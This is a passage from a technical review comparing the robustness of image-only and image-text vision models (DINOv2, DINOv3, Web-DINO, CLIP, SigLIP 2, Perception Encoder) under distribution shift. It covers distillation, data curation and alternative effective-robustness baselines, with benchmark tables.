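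Oquab and colleagues also trained a ViT-L from scratch. It averaged 69.5% over ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 74.5% for the distilled ViT-L and 77.0% for the ViT-g. These averages are higher than the individual scores in the table above would give, so the test procedure probably differed. Distillation removed two thirds of the gap between the two sizes, so model size would have a stronger effect if every model were trained from scratch, at least between ViT-L and ViT-g.

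Distillation therefore accounts for only about 5 of the 25 points by which DINOv2's ViT-L beats iBOT's ViT-L on average across these three tests. But it makes the smaller models poor evidence about the effect of training data, since much of their ability comes from the ViT-g.

### Passing on robustness with ImageNet photos

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K*, tested how much the images matter during distillation. Their method, Proteus, uses a DINOv2 model as the teacher but shows the student only ImageNet's 1.2 million training photos. The student starts from random weights and learns to reproduce the teacher's features in three ways:

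- It matches the class token.
- It matches the complete set of features, including those for individual patches.
- It predicts the teacher's features for patches that the student can't see.

Zhang and colleagues left out ImageNet's labels because they found that training on labels tied the student too closely to the 1,000 classes. They then used linear probes to compare Proteus with the official DINOv2 models of the same size.

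| Size | Distilled on | Teacher | Sketch | A | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/14 | LVD-142M | ViT-g | 40.2 | 34.1 | 53.4 |
| ViT-S/14 | ImageNet | ViT-B | 39.8 | 31.1 | 51.0 |
| ViT-B/14 | LVD-142M | ViT-g | 50.5 | 55.5 | 63.9 |
| ViT-B/14 | ImageNet | ViT-L | 51.0 | 52.4 | 63.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | LVD-142M | ViT-g | 59.4 | 71.4 | 74.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | ViT-g | 59.8 | 68.7 | 73.9 |

The ViT-L pair gives the cleanest comparison because both students had the same teacher. Proteus is within a point of DINOv2 on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, and 2.7 points behind on ImageNet-A. Proteus was trained on less than 1% as many images, nearly all of them photos. It trails on ImageNet-A at every model size, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may come from the lack of training data.

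A student can therefore become much better at recognising drawings without seeing many of them. This is evidence against the idea that a model must itself have trained on the kinds of images in a shifted test. The student likely improves because the teacher's response to a photo contains far more information than a label. If the teacher's features depend more on an object's shape than its texture, a student that copies them on photos would also learn to rely more on shape, which would help with drawings.

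The student's performance depends heavily on its teacher. DeiT, an earlier method, also distils on ImageNet's photos but uses labels and a teacher trained on ImageNet. Its ViT-B scored 36.0% on ImageNet-Sketch and 50.7% on ImageNet-R, compared with 51.0% and 63.4% for Proteus. When Zhang and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with CLIP as the teacher, the student gained CLIP's strengths. It recognised 87.6% of traffic signs in a German dataset, compared with 76.4% for the student taught by DINOv2 and 88.2% for an official CLIP model of similar size.

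Proteus's teacher was trained on LVD-142M, so its results don't show that ImageNet's photos are enough to create DINOv2's robustness. Testing that would require a teacher trained without those web images, such as the ViT-g that Oquab and colleagues trained on the full ImageNet. That model's 73.5% on ImageNet-A suggests that it would do well on difficult photos. Its scores on drawings would be more informative, because they would show whether DINOv2's robustness to changes in style depends on the web images.

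## Image-only and image-text models compared on the same images and tests

DINOv2 and OpenCLIP learned from different images, so comparing their scores can't isolate the effect of captions. A stricter experiment is to train one model with captions and another without them on the same images. Researchers can also compare existing models using the same classifier, input size and test sets. This comparison is weaker, but it at least removes differences in evaluation.

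### Instagram photos with and without hashtags

Singh and colleagues came close to the stricter experiment, but used hashtags instead of captions. SWAG and SEER were both trained on public Instagram photos, and both families included a RegNetY 128GF network. The table shows ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning on some or all of ImageNet's labelled images. The SEER scores come from an earlier paper by SEER's developers.

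| Network | Pretraining | 1% of labels | 10% of labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNetY 128GF | SEER, 1 billion photos | 57.5 | 76.7 | 83.8 |
| RegNetY 256GF | SEER, 1 billion photos | 60.5 | 77.9 | 84.2 |
| RegNetY 128GF | SWAG, 3.6 billion photos with hashtags | 79.2 | 84.1 | 87.9 |
| RegNetY 128GF, starting from a hashtag classifier | SWAG, 3.6 billion photos with hashtags | 82.0 | 84.5 | 87.8 |

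With 1% of the ImageNet labels, or about 13 photos per class, the hashtag-trained network was almost 22 points more accurate than the SEER network of the same design. With all the labels, it was 4 points more accurate. It probably needed fewer examples to learn ImageNet's classes because it had already learned from hashtags which photos show the same kind of thing. Needing fewer examples could indirectly help robustness, since the classifiers that Radford and colleagues fitted to a few images per class kept more of CLIP's effective robustness than fully fitted ones. But the comparison between SWAG and SEER covers only ImageNet accuracy, so it can't confirm this.

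The photos weren't quite the same either. SEER's were a random sample, while SWAG used only photos with at least one hashtag from its list. SWAG also repeated photos with rare hashtags about 100 times, until they made up 30% of training. Hashtags therefore affected which photos SWAG's network saw as well as what it learned to predict.

Singh and colleagues warned that larger image-only models might change the result. Later image-only models have at least narrowed the gap. DINOv3 reaches 88.4% on ImageNet with only a linear probe, although it uses 512-pixel images, while the networks in the table used 224-pixel images.

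### The same images with and without captions

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained a CLIP model and a DINO model on the same 10 million images from DataComp, a public collection of captioned web images. Both models used the ViT-B/16 design and made 20 passes through the data, but DINO was trained without the captions. With linear probes, CLIP scored 65.8% on ImageNet and 53.0% on ImageNet-V2, and DINO scored 66.4% and 53.5%. Both models are within 0.2 points of zero effective robustness, measured against the baseline from Andreassen and colleagues.

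Liu and colleagues conclude that the scale of the training data determines robustness and that language helps with finer distinctions. Their controlled experiment varied the captions but not the scale, so it supports only the claim that captions made no difference on ImageNet-V2. That result was predictable, because even OpenAI's CLIP loses nearly all its effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 after it is fitted to ImageNet. The only other shift they tested was CIFAR-10.1, where DINO lost 6.1 points and CLIP lost 7.9.

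Captions did help in telling similar things apart. CLIP identified 74.7% of car models and 52.3% of bird species, compared with DINO's 54.1% and 43.0%. Liu and colleagues then searched for pairs of images that one model rated as very similar and the other did not. CLIP tended to group images by the object or writing in them, even when their visual style differed, while DINO responded more to colours and style. If this holds generally, image-only models should do worse on drawings when their classifier has learned from photos. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch test this, but Liu and colleagues didn't run either.

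#### Web-SSL

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, ran a similar experiment with 200 times as many images, using 2 billion image-text pairs from MetaCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP's data collection. Their image-only family, Web-SSL, includes masked autoencoders, but its main models follow the DINOv2 recipe and are called Web-DINO. They trained Web-DINO and CLIP models of five sizes at 224 pixels, showing each image once and keeping each method's recipe the same across sizes.

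Their main test was visual question answering, in which a system answers written questions about images. They froze each backbone, connected it to the language model Llama-3 8B, and trained the combination to answer questions. The table gives the average score over 16 benchmarks.

| Parameters | Web-DINO, question answering | CLIP, question answering | Web-DINO, ImageNet linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
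| 1 billion | 49.0 | 52.3 | 84.7 |
| 2 billion | 50.8 | 53.0 | 85.2 |
| 3 billion | 51.7 | 53.2 | 85.7 |
| 5 billion | 52.8 | 52.5 | 85.8 |
| 7 billion | 53.9 | 53.0 | 86.0 |

CLIP scored higher at the smaller sizes but hardly improved with size, while Web-DINO kept improving and overtook it at 5 billion parameters. Repeating the 2 billion training images to reach a total of 8 billion raised the largest Web-DINO's average to 55.2 and its ImageNet accuracy to 86.5%. A larger network helped only when the training images were varied, as Web-DINO models trained on ImageNet alone stayed at about 46 on question answering from 1 billion to 5 billion parameters.

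The matched CLIP models may not show CLIP at its best, because an existing MetaCLIP model that had seen 12.8 billion pairs scored 54.8, higher than any of them. However, Fan and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter Web-DINO stayed ahead of a CLIP model of the same size when both trained for longer.

Captions helped most on the four benchmarks about charts, documents and other text in images, where the smallest Web-DINO trailed CLIP by 13 points and the largest by 4. Fan and colleagues then kept only the 1.3% of images that showed charts, tables or documents, and trained a 2-billion-parameter Web-DINO on those for the same number of steps. Its score on these benchmarks rose from 26.8 to 40.4, above the 36.1 of a CLIP model trained on all the images and their captions. An image-only model might likewise learn to handle drawings if enough of its training images were drawings, but Fan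 and colleagues didn't test this.

Fan and colleagues also didn't test either family on the ImageNet variants, and they evaluated the matched CLIP models only on question answering. The comparison that would test most directly whether captions add robustness at this scale is missing, even though they trained the models needed for it. On ImageNet itself, they compared Web-DINO with the existing MetaCLIP model, which scored 86.4%, about the same as the best Web-DINO, but the two models differ in size and length of training.

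Web-DINO isn't entirely independent of language either, because its training images came from MetaCLIP, which selects images by their text, as CLIP's developers did.

### How Meta chose DINOv3's images

DINOv2's images came mostly from searches for pictures that resembled ImageNet, and Web-DINO's came from the broader web. For DINOv3, Meta combined similarity search with a method that aims for even coverage. According to *DINOv3*, the researchers started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts and built a training set with three parts:

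- **Balanced images.** Following Vo and colleagues, they clustered the images repeatedly by their DINOv2 features, from 200 million small clusters up to 25,000 large ones, and sampled evenly across them. This gave 1.689 billion images (LVD-1689M).
- **Retrieved images.** They searched the pool for images similar to those in chosen datasets, much as they had for LVD-142M.
- **Existing datasets.** They added ImageNet, the full ImageNet and a collection of street scenes without changing them.

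One in ten of DINOv3's training steps used only photos from the 1,000-class ImageNet. With 4,096 images per step and a million steps, this amounts to about 320 passes through ImageNet's training set. DINOv3's training never used the labels, but it gave the model far more exposure to ImageNet's photos than a typical image-text model gets.

The researchers compared the ingredients by training a model on each for 200,000 steps.

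| Training images | ImageNet | ObjectNet | iNaturalist 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the pool | 84.8 | 70.3 | 70.1 |
| Balanced by clustering | 85.4 | 72.3 | 81.3 |
| Retrieved by similarity | 86.7 | 70.7 | 86.0 |
| Full mixture | 87.2 | 72.8 | 87.0 |

Retrieval raised accuracy by 1.9 points on ImageNet but only 0.4 on ObjectNet, while balancing raised it by 0.6 points on ImageNet and 2.0 on ObjectNet. An ordinary model that improved by 1.9 points on ImageNet would probably gain more than 0.4 on ObjectNet, so retrieval seems to have slightly lowered effective robustness on ObjectNet, and balancing seems to have raised it. These differences are small, and the researchers report no scores on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch for the four models.

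SEER also learned from random photos, taken from Instagram. Its 10-billion-parameter network reached 79.8% on ImageNet with a linear probe, 5 points below the model trained on the random sample. Much of SEER's weakness therefore probably came from its training method and network design rather than from the lack of curation.

#### Changes to the network and training

DINOv3 has 6.7 billion parameters, about six times as many as DINOv2. Its training replaces DINO's centring step with the Sinkhorn method that SEER used, and keeps the learning rate constant so that training can continue for as long as results improve. The model encodes patch positions relative to each other, and their coordinates are randomly rescaled during training, which makes it less sensitive to image size.

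Long training created a problem. Accuracy on whole images kept rising, but the features of individual patches became less precise, which hurt tasks such as outlining objects. The researchers countered this with Gram anchoring, which adds the loss

L_Gram = ‖X_S·X_Sᵀ − X_G·X_Gᵀ‖²

Each row of X_S is the current network's feature vector for one patch, scaled to length 1, and X_G holds the same for an earlier version of the network. The products contain the similarity of every pair of patches, so the loss keeps the pattern of similarities close to the earlier one but lets the features themselves change. Gram anchoring improved a segmentation score from 50.3 to 55.7 but barely changed ImageNet accuracy, which went from 88.2% to 88.0%, so it is unlikely to explain DINOv3's gains in classification under shift. The researchers then briefly trained the network on larger images, which improved ObjectNet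 accuracy at high resolutions and slightly reduced it at low ones.

### Eight backbones under one protocol

*DINOv3* also has the broadest comparison of image-only and image-text backbones under a single protocol. The researchers froze each backbone, trained a linear classifier on ImageNet for 10 passes, and chose the learning rate using the ImageNet validation set. Every model processed 1,024 patches per image, so models with 14-pixel patches received 448-pixel images and those with 16-pixel patches received 512-pixel images.

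The AIMv2 backbone learns from images and text by predicting both piece by piece, so it uses captions without a contrastive loss. Franca is an image-only backbone trained on openly available data. PEcore is the main version of Perception Encoder. The last column uses the baseline from Andreassen and colleagues.

| Backbone | Learned from | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | A | ObjectNet | Effective robustness on V2 |
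|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEcore ViT-G/14 | Images and text | 89.3 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 89.0 | 80.2 | +0.3 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-g/16 | Images and text | 89.1 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 84.6 | 78.6 | +0.6 |
| AIMv2, 3 billion parameters | Images and text | 87.9 | 79.5 | 82.3 | 67.1 | 74.5 | 69.0 | +0.3 |
| EVA-CLIP-18B | Images and text | 87.9 | 79.3 | 85.2 | 64.0 | 81.6 | 71.9 | +0.1 |
| Web-DINO, 7 billion parameters | Images | 85.9 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 64.0 | 71.6 | 69.7 | +0.7 |
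| Franca ViT-g/14 | Images | 84.8 | 75.3 | 67.6 | 49.5 | 56.5 | 54.5 | +0.3 |
| DINOv2 ViT-g/14 | Images | 87.3 | 79.5 | 81.1 | 65.4 | 81.7 | 66.4 | +1.1 |
| DINOv3, 7 billion parameters | Images | 88.4 | 81.4 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 86.9 | 79.0 | +1.4 |

DINOv3 comes within 2.1 points of PEcore on every shifted test, and its slightly lower ImageNet accuracy would predict part of that deficit. It trails SigLIP 2 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-R but leads it by 2.3 on ImageNet-A. DINOv3 almost entirely closes the 11-point gap by which DINOv2 trailed PEcore on ImageNet-R, so learning without captions does not by itself impose a gap that large. On ImageNet-V2, DINOv3 and DINOv2 have the highest effective robustness in the table, although the differences are about the size of the usual scatter.

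Training with captions also doesn't guarantee good results under shift. AIMv2 is slightly more accurate than DINOv2 on ImageNet and about as good on ImageNet-R, but 7 points worse on ImageNet-A. The four image-text models differ by up to 10 points on ImageNet-R, far more than the gap between DINOv3 and the best of them. AIMv2 and EVA-CLIP-18B have the same ImageNet accuracy, but AIMv2 is better on ImageNet-Sketch and worse on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. EVA-CLIP-18B is about six times as large, so this comparison is weak evidence on whether the contrastive loss itself matters.

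Franca has the same nominal size as DINOv2 but scores 12 points lower on ObjectNet and 25 points lower on ImageNet-A. Its ImageNet accuracy is 2.5 points lower, which would account for most of the ImageNet-A difference under Taori and colleagues' rule that each point on ImageNet corresponds to at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Image-only training can evidently produce quite poor results as well as very good ones.

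Testing every model with the same protocol can still put some at a disadvantage. EVA-CLIP-18B scored 95.7% on ImageNet-R and 82.2% on ObjectNet in its developers' zero-shot tests, about 10 points higher on each than with this linear probe. Fitting the probe to ImageNet probably caused much of the loss, as it does for other image-text models. Resolution may also have contributed, because EVA-CLIP-18B was trained on 224-pixel images and tested here on 448-pixel ones. The table therefore shows how well a linear classifier trained on ImageNet performs with each backbone's features, and the same features may support higher accuracy.

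The original table also lists Google's JFT classifiers, but those scores come from the ViT-22B paper, which followed a slightly different protocol. They are not directly comparable with the rows above, so they can't be used to show that labels are better than captions for renditions or worse for household objects.

Images that contain text remain a clearer weakness of image-only training. On a dataset of German traffic signs, accuracy was 78.2% for DINOv2, 87.5% for DINOv3 and 94.8% for PEcore. On a large set of logos, it was 52.9% for DINOv2, 86.0% for DINOv3 and 93.2% for PEcore.

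### What Web-DINO and DINOv2 suggest about curation

Web-DINO and DINOv2 use the same training method but were trained on very different image collections. Web-DINO scores lower than DINOv2 on ImageNet (by 1.4 points), ImageNet-V2 (2.4), ImageNet-R (5.5) and ImageNet-A (10.1), but 3.3 points higher on ObjectNet.

The difference on ImageNet-A may follow from the difference in ImageNet accuracy rather than reflect a separate benefit of curation. By Taori and colleagues' rule, 1.4 points on ImageNet correspond to at least 11 on ImageNet-A. ObjectNet is more informative because Web-DINO does better there despite its lower ImageNet accuracy, so any baseline that rises with ImageNet accuracy would give it higher effective robustness on that test. DINOv2's training data, most of which is ImageNet images or similar ones, may have mainly improved its recognition of ImageNet-like photos. Broader web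 images may include more objects seen from odd angles or in untidy rooms.

Size, rather than data curation, could plausibly explain Web-DINO's lead on ObjectNet. Web-DINO has over six times as many parameters as DINOv2, and larger networks tend to improve most on ObjectNet, as ViT-22B and EVA-CLIP-8B did. DINOv3's data experiment is also evidence against the idea that curation lowers ObjectNet accuracy, since the model trained on retrieved images scored slightly higher there than the one trained on a random sample. Most plausibly, choosing images for their resemblance to ImageNet improves ImageNet accuracy more than ObjectNet accuracy, and Web-DINO's outright lead is partly due to its size.

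The size of the larger Web-DINO models probably also hides part of their loss on ImageNet. The smallest Web-DINO has nearly the same design as DINOv2's ViT-g and saw about as many images in training, roughly 2 billion. With 224-pixel images it scored 84.7%, compared with 86.5% for DINOv2. Image resolution also complicates the comparison, because DINOv2 finished its training on larger images and only some versions of Web-DINO did. Scores on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet are especially sensitive to resolution.

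#### Drawings with and without captions

Because the CLIP scores are missing, the closest available comparison is between Web-DINO and OpenCLIP-G, which learned from 2 billion captioned web images. Oquab and colleagues tested OpenCLIP-G with a linear probe too, and its ImageNet accuracy of 86.2% is close to Web-DINO's 85.9%. Their ImageNet-V2 scores are almost identical. OpenCLIP-G scores 12.2 points higher on ImageNet-R and 2.4 points higher on ImageNet-Sketch, while Web-DINO scores 7.8 points higher on ImageNet-A.

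The training collections differ, and Web-DINO is larger and was tested on larger images. Its size and the larger test images should favour it, which makes its weak result on renditions more striking. That result agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that CLIP groups images by object across styles more than DINO does. Captions directly link photos and cartoons of the same object, so they probably help with renditions when the training images are ordinary web images.

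DINOv3, which also trained without captions, has about as many parameters as the largest Web-DINO but scores 15.5 points higher on ImageNet-R, 7.3 on ImageNet-Sketch, 15.3 on ImageNet-A and 9.3 on ObjectNet. Neither size nor the amount of training seems to explain this, since DINOv3's main training phase covered about 4.1 billion images and the longest Web-DINO run covered 8 billion. The remaining possible explanations are the choice of images, the changes to the training recipe and the final training stage on larger images. In DINOv3's own data experiment, replacing random images with the full mixture added 2.5 points on ObjectNet. If the gain were the same for Web-DINO, the choice of images would explain only about a quarter of the 9.3-point difference. No similar estimate is possible for drawings.

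### Smaller models of equal size

The largest models in the common table range from about 1 billion to 18 billion parameters. *DINOv3* also compares smaller backbones of roughly equal size, again with linear probes and the same number of patches. It measures their reference accuracy on ReaL, the relabelled version of ImageNet's validation set.

| Size | Backbone | ReaL | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
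| ViT-B | PEcore | 87.5 | 68.4 | 57.9 |
| ViT-B | SigLIP 2 | 89.3 | 80.6 | 66.9 |
| ViT-B | DINOv2 | 89.0 | 68.4 | 57.3 |
| ViT-B | DINOv3 | 89.3 | 76.7 | 64.1 |
| ViT-L | PEcore | 90.1 | 87.7 | 74.9 |
| ViT-L | SigLIP 2 | 90.1 | 89.2 | 75.0 |
| ViT-L | DINOv2 | 89.7 | 79.1 | 64.7 |
| ViT-L | DINOv3 | 90.2 | 88.1 | 74.8 |

At the ViT-B size, SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 have the same reference accuracy, but SigLIP 2 scores 3.9 points higher on ImageNet-R and 2.8 higher on ObjectNet. At the ViT-L size, its lead shrinks to 1.1 and 0.2 points. Captions may help small models more, as they helped the smaller CLIP models in Fan and colleagues' question-answering tests. The trend is uncertain because Meta distilled DINOv3's smaller models from the 7-billion-parameter one, so their scores don't show how well a small model would do if it learned from images by itself. PEcore's ViT-B scores well below DINOv3's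 on both shifted tests, so captions aren't enough to give a small model an advantage.

Distillation also worked across network designs. Meta used the large DINOv3 to teach ConvNeXts, a family of convolutional networks, and compared them with ConvNeXts trained on the full ImageNet's labels. With 256-pixel images, the largest label-trained network scored 89.6% on ReaL, 58.4% on ImageNet-R and 55.0% on ObjectNet. The distilled network of the same size scored 88.9%, 81.3% and 59.3%. It was slightly less accurate on ImageNet's photos but 23 points better on renditions, so DINOv3's robustness to changes in style doesn't depend on its transformer design. With 512-pixel images, the label-trained network fell to 46.6% on ImageNet-R while the distilled one rose to 82.4%, so a comparison at this resolution alone would have greatly exaggerated the benefit of distillation.

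### Giving DINOv3 a text encoder

A linear probe may not capture everything a backbone has learned, so comparing the same models zero-shot is also useful. Meta's researchers froze DINOv3's ViT-L and trained a text encoder to match it, as in LiT. They also trained two extra transformer layers on top of the backbone, so captions had some influence on the final image features. The table compares the result with an earlier version built on DINOv2 and with image-text models of the same size. All the models processed 576 patches per image.

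| ViT-L model, zero-shot | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.6 | 77.5 | 89.0 | 72.3 |
| EVA-02-CLIP | 80.4 | 82.9 | 93.2 | 78.5 |
| SigLIP 2 | 83.1 | 84.3 | 95.7 | 84.4 |
| Perception Encoder | 83.5 | 89.0 | 95.2 | 84.7 |
| DINOv2 with a text encoder | 81.6 | 83.2 | 88.8 | 74.5 |
| DINOv3 with a text encoder | 82.3 | 85.4 | 93.0 | 80.5 |

DINOv3 beats the original CLIP on all four tests, by 4 points on ImageNet-R and about 8 on both ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. A backbone trained without captions can therefore classify images zero-shot more accurately than CLIP under distribution shift, once a text encoder is available.

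DINOv2's ViT-L scores nearly 10 points higher on both ImageNet-R and ObjectNet with the text encoder, zero-shot, than with the linear probe, even though the probe used more patches. LiT had a similar effect on Google's JFT backbones, so an ImageNet classifier seems to leave robust features unused whether the backbone learned from labels or from images alone. The two extra layers could account for part of DINOv2's gain.

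SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder regain a lead over DINOv3 when the models are tested zero-shot. With linear probes, these three ViT-L backbones were the strongest and scored within 0.2 points of each other on ObjectNet. Zero-shot, DINOv3 trails the other two by about 4 points on ObjectNet and 2 to 3 points on ImageNet-R. Learning from captions may have given the SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder backbones features that the probe didn't use. The difference could equally come from the text encoders, because those of SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder were trained together with the backbone on tens of billions of image-text pairs, while DINOv3's was fitted to a backbone that was already finished.

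## Whether one ImageNet score can serve as the reference for all models

Effective robustness is normally measured relative to ImageNet accuracy. Models trained on other images may score low on ImageNet simply because their training data differs from it, so some of the robustness in the earlier comparisons, especially the zero-shot ones, could come from the choice of reference.

### Changing the reference

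Shi and colleagues tested this with 36 models trained on ImageNet and 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M. ImageNet already has a matching test set, so they only had to make one for YFCC. They labelled a photo if its tags matched exactly one ImageNet class, and held out 50 photos per class from training, for 451 classes.

On ImageNet-V2, switching the reference from ImageNet to YFCC mostly turned the YFCC models' advantage into a deficit. On ImageNet-R, the switch removed the advantage but didn't reverse it.

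The same thing happens with models trained without captions. Shi and colleagues compared classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with classifiers trained on ImageNet, using CIFAR-10.2, another newer test set for CIFAR-10. With CIFAR-10 accuracy as the only reference, the ImageNet classifiers averaged +3.9 points of effective robustness and the CIFAR-10 classifiers averaged −1.7. With accuracy on both datasets as the reference, the averages were +0.6 and −0.8. A mismatch between the training data and the reference is evidently enough to make ordinary classifiers look robust.

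### A baseline with two references

Their remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from two reference accuracies at once:

β(x, y) = expit(w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b)

Here x is accuracy on ImageNet, y is accuracy on the test set from the other training collection, and expit(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts a logit back into an accuracy. Least-squares regression on the logit scale gives w_x, w_y and b. If w_y is zero, the formula reduces to the usual baseline, which is a line. Otherwise the baseline is a plane, and a model's effective robustness is its height above that plane.

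Fitting a plane requires models with many different combinations of x and y. Shi and colleagues compared ImageNet with YFCC, and then with a random sample of 15 million image-text pairs from LAION-400M, a public web collection. To vary x and y, they trained models on 5% to 50% of each dataset and on mixtures of the two being compared. Each comparison used more than 100 models.

The table gives each result first with ImageNet as the only reference and then with both references. R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the baseline explains. The last two columns give average effective robustness in points.

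| Web data | Shifted test | R² | ImageNet models | YFCC or LAION models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | ImageNet-V2 | 0.990 / 0.999 | −1.2 / −0.2 | +1.7 / −0.2 |
| YFCC | ImageNet-R | 0.879 / 0.965 | −2.8 / −0.4 | +3.4 / +1.1 |
| YFCC | ImageNet-Sketch | 0.928 / 0.945 | −1.3 / +0.1 | +1.9 / +0.9 |
| YFCC | ObjectNet | 0.903 / 0.936 | −1.0 / +0.7 | +3.3 / +1.3 |
| LAION | ImageNet-V2 | 0.992 / 0.999 | −1.2 / +0.1 | +1.4 / 0.0 |
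| LAION | ImageNet-R | 0.216 / 0.982 | −9.5 / −0.5 | +9.5 / −0.7 |
| LAION | ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 / 0.937 | −7.6 / −0.7 | +8.7 / −1.1 |
| LAION | ObjectNet | 0.849 / 0.906 | −1.9 / +1.1 | +4.2 / +1.8 |

The ImageNet models score below zero in the one-reference results because the baseline was fitted to all the models, whereas Taori and colleagues fitted theirs only to ordinary ImageNet models. The difference between the last two columns is therefore the fairest measure of the web models' advantage. For LAION on ImageNet-R, this difference falls from 19 points to about zero. Averaged over the four tests, effective robustness falls from 2.6 to 0.8 points for the YFCC models and from 6.0 to 0.0 for the LAION models. Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more robust than standard classifiers in this sense.

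Adding a variable to a regression never worsens its fit, so a better test is to predict the scores of a model left out of the fit. One such model was an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 trained on the full LAION-400M, which has more than 25 times as many pairs as the LAION models in the fit were trained on. The plane fitted to both references predicted this model's scores well on three test sets, where its effective robustness was 0.4 points on ImageNet-V2, −1.3 on ImageNet-Sketch and −1.4 on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-R, the model still scored 7.5 points above the plane.

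### What the second reference takes away

These results show that an ImageNet score alone can't separate robustness from a mismatch in training data, but they don't rule out that training on LAION helps under shift. If LAION's variety improves a model's accuracy on both other LAION images and drawings, adjusting for LAION accuracy removes part of the benefit that the varied-images explanation describes.

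This is a particular concern for drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimated in 2024 that renditions make up 8 to 14% of a deduplicated LAION-400M, compared with about 1% or less of ImageNet's training images. A test set sampled from LAION probably contains some drawings too, so LAION accuracy would partly measure how well a model recognises drawings. That could be why adding LAION accuracy improves the fit so much on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Shi and colleagues assume that the two reference sets are closer to each other than to the shifted tests, but acknowledge that the shifted tests may be more familiar to models trained on web data.

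There is also a practical reason to keep ImageNet as the reference. Crabbé and colleagues accept that no group of models stands out once YFCC serves as a reference too, but they still measure shifts from ImageNet because that is where zero-shot CLIP clearly differs from other models. Someone predicting a model's accuracy on drawings from its ImageNet score can do so much more accurately if they know the model is CLIP. The one-reference measure describes that difference correctly, but it should not be treated as evidence that CLIP's training method copes better with unfamiliar images.

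One of the two-reference results concerns image-only learning. SLIP models train on YFCC's pairs with both CLIP's objective and SimCLR's image-only objective. With both references, SLIP models averaged 3.2 points of effective robustness, while CLIP models from the same developers averaged −1.3. On ObjectNet, the figures were 5.0 and 1.5. An image-only objective may therefore add some robustness that the plane doesn't predict. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion because SimCLR's altered views of each photo arguably change the training data.

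#### A single reference based on mistakes

In *LCA-on-the-Line*, Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024) proposed a different reference that doesn't require a second dataset. They pooled 39 image-text models with 36 classifiers trained on ImageNet labels. Across the pool, ImageNet accuracy explained 96% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-V2, but only 27% on ObjectNet, 8% on ImageNet-Sketch, 2% on ImageNet-R and 1% on ImageNet-A.

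Their alternative measures how bad a model's ImageNet mistakes are. Taking a husky for a dalmatian is a small mistake, and taking it for a truck is a large one. For a true class y and a wrong prediction y′, the distance is

D(y′, y) = f(y) − f(N(y, y′))

where N(y, y′) is the most specific WordNet category that contains both classes, and f measures how specific a category is. The average over a model's mistakes explained 92% of the variation on ObjectNet, 82% on ImageNet-Sketch, 78% on ImageNet-R and 70% on ImageNet-A, but only 34% on ImageNet-V2.

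This measure would work for any model that predicts ImageNet classes, even if its training data is secret. However, the pool contained no JFT, hashtag or image-only models trained on the web. The measure may also partly reflect the readout. A text encoder tends to give similar vectors to similar class names, which could lead zero-shot models to make milder mistakes whatever their backbones have learned. Testing linear probes on the same backbones would help settle this.

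### What JFT, Instagram and LVD-142M would require

The two-reference method needs test images from each training collection, labelled with ImageNet's classes, and dozens of models trained on different amounts and mixtures of the data. Outsiders can't get these for JFT, Instagram or LVD-142M. Shi and colleagues say their method doesn't apply directly to models with private training data, but suggest it could be extended to SEER and SWAG.

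Google and Meta could make the test sets themselves, using the existing class maps for JFT's labels and Instagram's hashtags. The labels would be noisy, but so are labels made from YFCC's tags. Training enough models would cost more than making the test sets, although Google already has BiT networks trained on random fractions of JFT.

Until someone does this, the objection applies as much to the zero-shot JFT classifiers' 5 to 6 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 as to CLIP's. The comparison between the two is more reliable, because ImageNet is a mismatched reference for both. The comparison would mislead only if the mismatch were much larger for one of them.

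Image-only models raise a further difficulty because their training images have no labels. Each web image retrieved for LVD-142M could be given the class of the ImageNet photo that led to it, but this would select images that a network found easy to match, which could favour similar networks. Web-DINO would be easier to test because its training images came with captions, which could supply labels even though the model never used them.

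An image-only model with a linear probe is also trained on data from two sources, web images for the backbone and ImageNet photos for the classifier. The pretraining data for DINOv2 and DINOv3 included ImageNet photos too. ImageNet is therefore a better-matched reference for these models with a linear probe than for zero-shot CLIP, and the objection is weaker for their scores.

### Similarity between training and test images

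Removing training images and retraining the model can show which images help, which a second reference can't do. In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed images from LAION so that it was no more similar to each test set than ImageNet is, then retrained the model.

They measured the similarity of two images as the cosine of the angle between their features in a CLIP model. They added ImageNet's photos to the pruned data and trained a new ViT-B/32 CLIP on the combined set.

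There was good reason to expect that pruning the training data would greatly reduce accuracy. LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images, while ImageNet's training set contains near-duplicates of only 0.04%. A CLIP model trained on LAION recognised up to 69% of the sketches that had duplicates in its training data, but 35% of those with no close match. The table shows the results of pruning the data separately for each test set.

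| Test set | Web images removed (millions) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 | 50.2 | 44.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 | 72.9 | 69.5 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.3 | 59.7 | 59.8 |
| ObjectNet | 0.3 | 44.0 | 43.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.1 | 23.3 | 23.0 |

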